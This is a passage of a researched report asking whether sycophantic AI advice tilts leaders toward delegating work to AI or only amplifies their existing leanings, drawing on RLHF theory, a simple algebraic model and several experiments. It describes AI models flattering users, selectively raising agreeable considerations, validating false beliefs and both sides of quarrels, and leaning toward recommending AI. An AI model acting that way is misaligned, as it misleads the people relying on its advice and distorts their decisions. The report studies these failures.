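# Whether sycophantic AI advice favours delegation to AI or only reinforces what people already want

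## The two views and how to tell them apart

Sycophancy in AI is a system's tendency to agree with, praise or argue for what its user seems to want, more than the merits support. Researchers study it mainly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of this research is about models going along with users' false statements. Sycophancy raises a different question when someone who runs a company, a hospital or a ministry asks whether to hand part of that work over to AI.

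One view is that sycophantic advice pushes leaders to delegate more to AI than they otherwise would. The other is that it only reinforces what they already want. It would make leaders who are eager to delegate more eager and reluctant ones more reluctant, so the total amount delegated need not change.

In this report, the principal is the person or body that the AI advises and that makes the decision. Delegation means handing a decision or task from people to an AI system, and it comes in degrees. A bank can use AI to assist its workers (augmentation), for example by having software draft loan assessments for an officer to check, or it can dismiss the officer and let the software grant the loans (automation). The principal's stance is how far they favour or oppose a given delegation before taking advice.

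Validation means telling a person that their plan or inclination is right, and it is often deserved. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance. Deciding what the merits support is harder for advice about delegation than for a quiz, because a question such as whether a bank should automate its lending seldom has a known answer.

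Amplification means that advice moves each principal further in the direction they already favoured. A tilt is an average shift toward delegation across all principals, whatever its cause. If sycophancy favours delegation, advice should produce a tilt. If it only reinforces what principals already want, advice should produce amplification, with a tilt only where the principals already leaned toward delegation overall.

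### How training produces sycophancy

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices how to score answers, and the developer then trains the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the raters tend to favour answers that side with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

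Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing correlates positively with e^(βr) across the model's possible answers. When β is small, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

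The researchers then checked how often real reward models meet that condition. They took factual questions, added a mistaken opinion from the user, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased with the number of samples on those prompts and decreased on the rest. Training of this kind can therefore also teach a model to correct people, and the reward favoured correction on most of the prompts.

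In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that attributes the change to several modifications that each looked harmless alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the modifications together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

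Raters do not consistently prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large sets of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in every set. The margin was often largest where the user was right. It also depended on who did the rating. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the public site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited across five countries for another dataset slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

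The same researchers found two further sources of inappropriate agreement. The first is the AI judge that many developers now use in place of human raters. A judge told to reward "supportiveness" or "social harmony" may end up rewarding agreement. In an experiment on one small model, training with rubrics that stressed 20 such values, chosen because they seemed likely to have this effect, led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent for rubrics that stressed the opposite values. The second source had a larger effect and required no training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. The profiles were synthetic, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Still, an AI assistant that keeps notes on the executive it works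 for is closer to this situation than a chatbot answering a stranger.

### Gradual disempowerment and the hope for honest advisers

The dispute matters most to people who worry about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over society through many separate, individually reasonable handovers to AI. Kulveit and colleagues introduced the concept in 2025, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts that they contrasted it with older accounts of AI catastrophe in which people lose control suddenly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay largely critical of the idea, describes the argument in three domains. In the economy, people stop earning wages once AI does their work. In culture, AI systems come to produce most of what people consume. In politics, governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour lose a reason to look after them.

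*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggests calling this a "Phase 2" problem, one that remains after people have solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals intended for them) and prevented catastrophic misuse. *Why do we need social singularity?* critiques two such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mainly objects that the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, which is a different problem from everyone losing it.

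AI advice is a natural answer to the worry about gradual disempowerment. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes that everyone should have a capable AI representative loyal to them. It would help that person invest and bargain, point out their apparent mistakes, and notice when a change was about to take away their influence, such as a company slipping out of its shareholders' control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. They could have, and would presumably want, truthful assistants to warn them that their course led to disaster.

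That "presumably" matters a great deal. Greenblatt's proposal lets people ask not to receive unwelcome advice, but a sycophantic adviser withholds it without being asked. For example, a minister who sounds pleased with a plan to let an AI system decide benefit claims gets a memo on how to do it well, but no warning that the ministry may be unable to regain control of the decisions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents a similar scenario as the strongest case for a threat its author mostly doubts. In it, people increasingly prefer AI systems that play down the long-run risks, and sellers respond with products that flatter users into using them more.

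Honest advisers might also fail for reasons unrelated to flattery. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit's reply to Greenblatt, grants that personal representatives would help at the margin. But companies and states would have representatives too. Those would have far more computing power and could coordinate better, so a cheap personal model would probably lose to them.

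### The objection, and two replies to it

The worry that sycophantic advice favours delegation assumes a principal who is keen to delegate. The objection is that other principals are reluctant, and training rewards siding with the user in either case. Shapira and colleagues make this point about sycophancy in general, without discussing delegation. They write that the raters' bias is "not a global tilt toward any particular side of a debate" but a preference for endorsing whichever stance the prompt signals, and that it can operate on prompts that express opposite stances on one topic.

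Suppose a hospital director would rather leave triage to nurses. She asks an assistant about an AI triage system and lets her reluctance show. The assistant makes a fluent case for waiting, including the liability questions she hoped to hear about. This is consistent with what OpenAI reported after its faulty update, that the model validated doubts as well as urging impulsive actions.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) mathematically models a user who holds a hypothesis and an adviser who supplies examples drawn from what the world would look like if that hypothesis were true. Even a rational user who takes these examples for ordinary evidence is likely to grow more confident in the hypothesis, even if it is wrong. This result doesn't depend on which hypothesis the user started with, so the adviser would strengthen the belief "we should automate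 this" in the same way as "we should leave this alone".

Someone could accept nearly all of this and still expect more delegation, for two reasons. The first is that most executives and officials with the authority to adopt AI may already favour it, which surveys would have to establish. If they do, sycophantic advice mostly amplifies enthusiasm, because the people whose reluctance it would amplify have no part in the decision.

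The other argument appeals to competition. Suppose half the firms in an industry lean towards delegating to AI and half lean against it, and agreeable advisers strengthen both leanings. If firms that delegate work faster and more cheaply, as some models of competition assume, they take business from the rest, and eventually most surviving firms delegate. Amplification matters here because it widens the differences between firms on which competition acts.

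In both replies, the direction of the effect comes from the mix of principals or from the market, and the AI's agreement only enlarges it. Either reply could therefore fail even if AI advisers stayed as sycophantic as they are. Boards might lose enthusiasm for AI, or firms that delegated because of flattery might lose money and shrink. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects a similar counter-pressure in culture, where people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and others would copy those who flourish.

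An adviser may also favour AI when the principal has expressed no stance. The direction it favours in that case is its own lean. Flattery designed to increase use of a product would count as an own lean, since it serves the seller's preference whether or not the user shares it. An own lean is easy to mistake for sycophancy in conversation, because an enthusiast who hears "yes, automate it" cannot tell which of the two produced the answer.

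### A simple model

A little algebra separates them. Give each principal a stance s between −1 (wholly opposed to a delegation) and +1 (wholly in favour). The advice is

a = b + k·s

where b is the adviser's own lean and k is its sycophancy, the degree to which the advice bends toward the principal's stance. Positive advice argues for delegating. The principal gives the advice a weight w, so the stance afterwards is s + w·a. Averaged over all principals, the shift is

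w·(b + k·mean(s)).

If the advice has no lean of its own (b = 0), it produces a tilt only when people's average stance, mean(s), already differs from zero, and it then pushes that average further in the same direction. This is the objection that sycophancy only reinforces what people already want. The reply about enthusiasts describes the same case, since enthusiasts are a population with mean(s) above zero.

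Suppose 60 of 100 principals start at +0.4 and 40 at −0.4, with b = 0 and with k and w both 0.5. A supporter receives advice of 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.2, adds half of it to their stance, and moves to +0.5. An opponent moves to −0.5 in the same way. The average stance rises from +0.08 to +0.10, a change few surveys could detect. The effect on decisions depends on how much support a delegation needs.

| Stance needed to delegate | Delegations before advice | Delegations after advice |
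|---|---|---|
| Above −0.45 | 100 | 60 |
| Above 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Above +0.45 | 0 | 60 |

A high bar is realistic where a project needs a champion who will argue for the budget. Mild supporters would let the idea drop, but a little encouragement moves all 60 of them over the bar. A low bar describes AI that arrives by default, such as in a software update that stays on unless a manager objects. There the same sycophancy reduces delegation, because it leads mildly opposed managers to object when they would otherwise have let the update stand. With a bar at zero, sycophancy changes no decisions. Whether it favours delegation therefore depends on the bar, even when advisers and principals are identical, and attitudes alone are not enough to tell which bar applies.

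If the adviser also has its own lean toward AI of b = 0.2 and nothing else changes, supporters move twice as far as before, to +0.6. Opponents stay at −0.4 because the adviser's lean cancels its deference to their reluctance. The average rises by 0.12, and five-sixths of that comes from the lean.

However, the gap between the two camps grows from 0.8 to 1.0 in both versions, because a tilt that affects everyone equally cancels out of the difference. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) uses a measure of this kind, the gap in average choices between people who initially leaned opposite ways. Such a measure can detect amplification but would miss a tilt common to both groups.

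A researcher can estimate b and k for a given model with a stance-swap test, which puts the same case to the model from opposite stances and compares its answers. With stances of +0.4 and −0.4, the answers are b + 0.4k and b − 0.4k, so their average is b and their difference is 0.8k. A third version of the case, with no opinion in it, should also give b. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy research largely relies on comparing a neutral prompt with one carrying the user's view.

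If the neutral answer does not fall midway, the model gives way more readily to one side than to the other, and a single k does not describe it correctly. With k at 0.5 toward supporters and 0.25 toward opponents, a population split evenly between +0.4 and −0.4 would still tilt by 0.025, although b and mean(s) are both zero. The weight w may also be uneven. People who distrust AI with decisions may well distrust its advice, so agreement would move them less than it moves enthusiasts. Claims that agreement must cancel out across a balanced population depend on k and w each being the same for both sides.

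The model also represents advice only as pressure. Real advice contains information, and facts a principal had overlooked can move them away from their starting stance even when the tone is flattering, so a full account would need a term for this effect.

### Judging a tilt

A tilt toward delegation is not necessarily an error, since delegation may be the better choice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues seem to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad, when well-aligned systems might be more competent and less selfish than people. If principals are generally too cautious about delegating, an adviser that moves them all toward it is giving good advice.

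The measured effect of sycophantic advice also depends on what it is compared with. If the delegation in the example of the 100 principals is harmful and requires a stance above 0.2, 60 principals go ahead with no advice, and the same number go ahead with the sycophantic adviser from the first example. An honest adviser that answered −0.6 to everybody would bring the supporters down to +0.1, and none would go ahead. So even if the sycophantic adviser's agreement favours neither side, and it adds no delegations compared with no advice, it still allows 60 harmful ones that the adviser Greenblatt hopes for would have prevented.

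A researcher can test whether a model favours delegation by giving the same case to consultants or in-house specialists and checking whether the model recommends more delegation than they do. But human advisers have biases too. For example, a consultant may sell automation projects, and a department head may stand to lose staff. Comparing the model's answer with its answer to a neutral prompt shows how far the principal's stance changed the advice, though the neutral answer can itself be wrong.

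Later outcomes are the best test of a single decision to delegate, provided that someone also follows similar principals who declined. But outcomes take time to appear, and they can miss gradual disempowerment, because each handover is supposed to be reasonable for whoever makes it. Every bank that automated its lending could report lower costs and fewer bad loans, even though the people who used to have a say in who gets credit no longer did.

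## Does agreement push people further the way they were leaning?

### Siding with both parties to a quarrel

If sycophancy favours no particular position, a sycophantic model should side with whichever party to a dispute is asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. The team selected 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each quarrel from the viewpoint of the other party, the one at fault. Eleven models read the two versions separately and answered only whether the narrator was to blame.

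In this stance-swap test, a model with consistent standards should clear one narrator and blame the other. On average, the models cleared both in 48 per cent of pairs. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 for GPT-5, 40 for GPT-4o and 68 for a small version of Meta's Llama. When the models could answer at length, they accepted both narrators' framing of the quarrel in 76 per cent of pairs. The comparisons of answers that developers use in training also slightly favour validation. In advice conversations from three sets of such comparisons, 38 per cent of the preferred answers offered the user emotional validation, compared with 33 per cent of the rejected ones.

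Flaws in the retold posts inflate the 48 per cent somewhat, because a model can reasonably clear a narrator when the retelling omits the worst thing they did. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52 per cent of the retellings had lost important details, and that keeping only the faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is deference to the user. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. The share of pairs in which the model cleared both sides changed little, from 40 to 35 per cent for GPT-4o and from 67 to 68 per cent for a larger Llama model. Much of the agreement may therefore come from the model being given only one party's account. A hospital director who describes an AI triage system mainly through its liability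 problems also gives a one-sided account, so she could get a one-sided answer even from a model that ignored her wishes.

Newer models still side with both parties, but how often they do so depends on how people access them. Developers use a programming interface, or API, while the public mostly uses an app or website to which the company has added its own instructions. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) reran the test on 1,000 pairs in both settings.

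| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The study could not show which website features caused the differences. For three of the four models, though, a manager who uses the ordinary website would probably get more agreement than a colleague using a tool their company built on the same model.

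### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

A model that agrees with everyone does not necessarily change what people do. In the largest test of how such a model affects decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30. Participants split money with a stranger, divided savings between a fund and a safe account, forecast a company's earnings, or rated a policy that would raise both incomes and prices. Most of the decisions involved real money. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick ones likely to produce a particular result.

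After reading about a decision, participants clicked a button to show which of two directions they were leaning. For example, when deciding how much money to send to a stranger, they indicated whether they were leaning towards little or nothing, or towards a substantial amount. They were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, talk to an ordinary chatbot first, or talk to a more sycophantic one first. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and were instructed to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one had one extra instruction, to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Participants started the conversation with a pre-written message, which they could edit, telling the chatbot which way they leaned. The conversations lasted about three minutes, and then participants made their final choice.

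To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that favoured one direction or the other and had another model mark which came up in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it suited the user's leaning, and about 62 per cent of the considerations it raised were on the user's side. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the figures were 58.7 points and 77 per cent.

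The effect on choices comes from a regression:

Choice = α + β₀·LeanUp + β₁·Chat·LeanUp + β₂·Chat·LeanDown + ε

In each task the researchers labelled one direction "up", such as sending more money. LeanUp is 1 for people who leaned that way and 0 for the rest, and LeanDown is the reverse. Chat is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. The last term, ε, is the variation the other terms don't explain. β₀ is the gap between the two groups without a chat, β₁ is the effect of the chat on people who leaned up, and β₂ is its effect on people who leaned down. If agreement pushes people further the way they were leaning, β₁ should be positive and β₂ negative, so the change in the gap, β₁ − β₂, should be positive. The results are in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

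| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on people leaning up (β₁) | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Effect on people leaning down (β₂) | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in the gap (β₁ − β₂) | −0.216 | −0.033 |

Without a chat the gap was 1.03, so the ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of it. People who decided without a chat had also stated a leaning first, so a natural drift back from first impulses cannot explain the result. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from the gap without a chat, but the difference between the two chatbots was highly significant. Sycophancy therefore widened the gap, while something else in the conversations narrowed it at least as much.

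The ordinary chatbot brought the camps closer in 25 of the 30 tasks, by a significant or nearly significant amount in ten. There was comparable evidence that it drove them apart in only one task, deciding how much to pay for coffee. Its effect did not differ significantly between moral and other decisions, or between decisions with and without a correct answer, although a chatbot might seem freer to encourage the user's preference when no answer is correct.

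If the advice tilted people in one direction, the coefficients β₁ and β₂ in this regression would not cancel out across the two camps. They nearly do, but we can infer little about a tilt from this, because "up" means giving money away in one task and expecting higher earnings in another. Detecting a tilt towards delegation would require a set of tasks in which "up" always meant more delegation.

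### Why the camps moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information influenced people more than its agreement did. Someone who leans toward an option has probably overlooked some reasons against it, so even the few that an agreeable chatbot raises have extra influence. A little validation may also make people more willing to listen, and users who expect flattery may discount it.

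Several results fit this account. On tasks with a correct answer, participants who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those who had not. The share of considerations on the user's side was the best predictor of the effect on choices, followed by the chatbot's agreement and then its flattery.

Some other explanations fit the data poorly. If flattery had annoyed people into reconsidering, the more sycophantic chatbot should have brought them closer together than the ordinary one, but it did the opposite. Extra time to think doesn't explain the result, since the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer. A chatbot that confused people could also push extreme choices toward the middle, and the researchers found some sign of this in the three tasks with only two options. When they replaced those choices with participants' certainty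 about which option was better, the overall effect shrank to 0.13 standard deviations but stayed negative. Confusion is also hard to reconcile with the improvement in accuracy.

Comparing the two chatbots gives a rough estimate of how much agreement affects the gap. The more sycophantic version's share of considerations on the user's side was about 15 percentage points higher than the ordinary version's, and the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider, or 0.012 per point. If the relationship is linear, a chatbot that gave both sides equal space would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the ordinary version. One that gave the user's side about 80 per cent of the space would have left the gap unchanged, and anything more one-sided would have widened it. A line through two points is weak evidence, although comparing the tasks with one another gives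 a similar slope. If the estimate is roughly right, ordinary sycophancy removes over a third of the moderating effect that a balanced adviser would have.

The ordinary chatbot made people more certain that they had chosen correctly, which is reasonable if they had learned something. The more sycophantic chatbot made people even more certain but reduced errors by less.

Few researchers expected these results. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 85 per cent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive the camps' choices apart. Only six predicted that it would bring them closer even though sycophancy itself pushed them apart. Most of the others who expected the camps to move closer thought that flattery would backfire.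 It is therefore risky to infer how advice will affect decisions from how agreeable it sounds.

### Who asks for advice, and whether they want more agreement

These averages could be misleading if people mostly turned to AI when it was most likely to strengthen their existing leaning. After participants had stated their leaning, Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether they would rather discuss this decision with the chatbot or save the conversation for a later decision. For a randomly chosen 1 per cent of participants, the researchers carried out one of these choices. People wanted help more often with complicated tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often with moral ones. The chatbot moderated choices at least as much in the tasks where people wanted its help as in the others.

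Participants who used AI tools at least once a week moved closer together than less frequent users did. Participants who named flattery as a drawback of AI were affected about as much as everyone else, so being aware of the problem did not visibly protect them.

The experiment fixed the number of conversations, so it shows which decisions people would bring to a chatbot but not who would consult one at all. Unlike the participants, executives can rephrase a question until the answer suits them, try several assistants, or ask only for help presenting a decision they have already made.

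The participants showed no preference for flattery that would push companies to make their chatbots more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. They preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by a larger margin, more than 5 percentage points. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much agreement as users like.

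They also sent the opening messages from the experiment to 54 other models. Every one raised more considerations for the user's side than against it, but 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Models released since 2024 showed no significant trend toward more sycophancy. This comparison used APIs, apart from some replies collected from ChatGPT itself. Klem and Peters found more sycophancy on three of four consumer websites than through the APIs, so the comparison may understate how much sycophancy the public encounters.

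### Experiments in which people became more entrenched

Political attitudes have moved in the direction most of the experts expected. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total, who talked to chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Some chatbots had instructions to validate the participant's view and others to challenge it. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the control group in the first experiment talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs instead.

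Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. These shifts after one short conversation are small, though someone who talks politics with an agreeable assistant every week might accumulate larger ones. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

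The third experiment separated validation from facts. When both chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the challenging one. When neither did, the researchers found no difference. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding about flattery. In both studies, the selection of arguments and facts influenced people more than the praise did.

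Participants consistently preferred the validating chatbot to the one that challenged them. This is compatible with the other experiment, where participants mildly disliked extra sycophancy. People may want some agreement, but little more than an ordinary chatbot already gives them.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tested the theory of biased examples with a guessing game. Its 557 participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule. A chatbot then gave them two more sequences, and after each one they could revise their guess and say how confident they were. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people assume something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so it doesn't help people tell which is right, whereas 2-8-14 shows that the guess is wrong.

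The five groups differed in how the chatbot behaved.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant, with no instruction about sequences | 11.8% |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one instructed to confirm every guess, and it raised people's confidence by a similar amount. Here too, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered more than warmth, since people who used the chatbot instructed to flatter them were no less likely to end up with the right answer than those who used the ordinary one.

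Batista and Griffiths also prove a result about averages that bears directly on whether amplification can produce a tilt. Suppose that everyone starts with the same beliefs, p(h), about a set of hypotheses. Each person proposes a hypothesis h\* with probability p(h\*), the adviser replies with a fitting example d drawn from p(d|h\*), and the person updates by Bayes' rule as if d were ordinary evidence:

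p(h|d) = p(d|h)·p(h) / Σ p(d|h′)·p(h′)

Over the whole population, the example d appears with probability Σ p(d|h\*)·p(h\*). This equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when we average over all the examples. That leaves p(h), so the average belief does not change.

For example, suppose 100 managers each think that automating a department has a 60 per cent chance of paying off. When they ask the adviser about it, 60 call it a good idea and 40 call it a bad one. The adviser gives each manager one case study, which has an 80 per cent chance of supporting the view that manager put forward, but the managers believe it is an impartial example. Afterwards, the 60 put the chance of success at 74 per cent on average, and the 40 put it at 39 per cent. The two groups now disagree, but the average over all 100 is still 60 per cent.

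The cancellation depends on people proposing each hypothesis in proportion to its probability. If all 100 managers instead asked about the more likely hypothesis, that automation would pay off, the average would rise to 74 per cent. A mild shared leaning can therefore become a substantial one, even though the adviser would have supported the opposite leaning just as readily.

### Why the results differ

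In another experiment, advice had no detectable effect on how much people chose to donate. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. The chatbot affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47 per cent. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant.

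The similar average donations are only limited evidence against amplification, because the average could have stayed the same if the chatbot had made generous people more generous and stingy people stingier. The researchers asked participants what they first planned to give only if they were about to receive advice. Those plans strongly predicted the final donations, but there is no matching figure for how closely people stick to a first plan without advice. A modest average effect is also possible, since the data only weakly favoured no effect over some difference between AI advice and no advice.

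The four studies disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compared different chatbots with different alternatives.

| Study | What people did | Chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Made 30 kinds of decision | Ordinary | No chat | Opposed camps moved closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Made 30 kinds of decision | Told to agree more | No chat | No clear change |
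| Rathje and colleagues | Rated political views | Ordinary GPT-4o | Chat about pets | No significant change in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues | Rated political views | Told to agree | Chat about pets | More extreme views |
| Batista and Griffiths | Guessed a rule | Ordinary GPT-5.1 | Chatbot giving random examples | Far fewer found the rule |
| Maier and colleagues | Divided a prize | Ordinary ChatGPT-5.5 | No advice | No significant change in the average |

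None of the ordinary chatbots made people significantly more extreme than those who had no AI advice on the subject. The bad result for an ordinary chatbot comes from the guessing game, which compared the chatbot with a source of unbiased examples and had no group without AI. An ordinary chatbot can be better than no adviser and still much worse than an impartial one. The rough estimate from the 30 decisions is consistent with this.

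The difference between beliefs and choices probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. People lose money on a bad investment, but they lose nothing by saying they feel more strongly about gun control. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Conlon and Schwardmann also asked people how confident they were that the right answer lay in the direction they had first leaned, and the ordinary chatbot did not widen the gap between the two groups on that measure either.

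How much people can learn from the chatbot may matter more. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about abortion, so a chatbot can tell them little that is new. People facing an unfamiliar savings problem can learn a lot from it, even if it takes their side. In the guessing game, the chatbot supplied all the new evidence, and participants had no other way to check a guess. If this explanation is right, agreement does the most harm when people either already know the arguments or depend entirely on the adviser for their facts.

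### What this means for delegation

None of the 30 tasks was about handing decisions to AI, nor were the political questions, the guessing game or the donation. The results still cast doubt on both views of sycophantic advice, because both depend on the assumption that talking to an agreeable chatbot leaves people more attached to what they already wanted. In the broadest experiment so far, talking to an ordinary chatbot left people less attached to what they already wanted.

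In the earlier example, 60 people mildly support a delegation (+0.4) and 40 mildly oppose it (−0.4). Closing a fifth of the gap between the two groups would bring them to about +0.32 and −0.32, and the average stance would fall slightly, from 0.08 to 0.06. If people went ahead only with a stance above +0.35, all 60 supporters would do so without advice, but none would after talking to the chatbot. Moderate sycophancy combined with useful information could therefore reduce delegation among people who mostly favour it.

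There is good reason to doubt that the effect would be as large for real principals. The participants had first seen each problem only a few minutes earlier, whereas a manager who has spent six months on an automation plan already knows most of what a chatbot would bring up. People who had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and so had more to learn, moved closer together by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the rest. This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

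The manager also has more at stake personally. A plan to automate a department may carry their name and affect their next promotion, which is seldom true of a choice about coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a decision involves people's identity or ego. The conversations in their study were also short and independent of one another, unlike those with an assistant that keeps notes on the executive it works for.

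The moderating effect also depends on which contrary points the assistant raises. The assistant might warn a minister about the cost of connecting an AI system to old databases but not mention how hard it would be to take benefit decisions back from the system later. Supporters and opponents of the system could then move closer together while both overlook the risk that matters most for gradual disempowerment.

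Greater certainty may matter even when people's choices hardly change. A manager who keeps the same plan but feels surer of it may argue harder for the budget, run a shorter trial or keep fewer people on hand to check the system. The experiments did not follow anyone long enough to show whether this happens.

Advice may also follow the user so closely that it hardly reflects the model's own preferences. When Maier and colleagues gave the model the donation decision without a participant, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. If advice about delegation works the same way, a model that strongly favours AI when nobody has expressed a view might still recommend only as much delegation as the manager it is advising seems ready to accept.

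## Do models favour AI when the user has expressed no preference?

In the donation experiment, the model's own preference almost disappeared when it was advising a person. Advice about delegation may work differently, because many users express no preference for the model to defer to. For example, a finance director who asks how to shorten the invoice process has not said whether they want more AI or less. If models tend to recommend AI in such cases, their advice will encourage delegation even without sycophancy.

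In the algebra set out earlier, a lean toward AI never reduces delegation, whatever the threshold for delegating, whereas sycophancy can reduce it when the threshold is low by making opponents more opposed. For example, if the adviser's sycophancy k is zero, its lean b is 0.2 and everyone gives its advice a weight of 0.5, everyone's stance rises by 0.1. The 60 mild supporters move from +0.4 to +0.5, and the 40 mild opponents from −0.4 to −0.3. If delegating requires a stance above +0.45, the number who delegate rises from none to 60. If it requires only a stance above −0.35, the number rises from 60 to 100.

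### How often models recommend AI

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested 11 models for a bias towards AI, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study started with 20 open questions about investments, study, careers and startups, such as "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?", each worded in five ways. The models had to return five ranked recommendations without explanations. A recommendation counted as AI if it contained a term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "prompt engineering".

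AI appeared in 75 per cent of the 1,100 lists. When it appeared, its highest position averaged 1.23, so it was usually at the top. It was included in 99 per cent of lists about startups and 99 per cent of lists about study, compared with 61 per cent of career lists and 41 per cent of investment lists. The rate for individual models ranged from 57 per cent for IBM's Granite to 86 per cent for Google's Gemma.

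Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. Machine learning is a sensible answer to a question about which skills are worth learning now, and a human careers adviser might give it too. All of the questions also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, and the researchers cite other work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. Two of the five startup questions asked specifically for software ideas. Models might recommend AI less often if asked which skills will still be useful in 30 years.

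### Salaries and degrees

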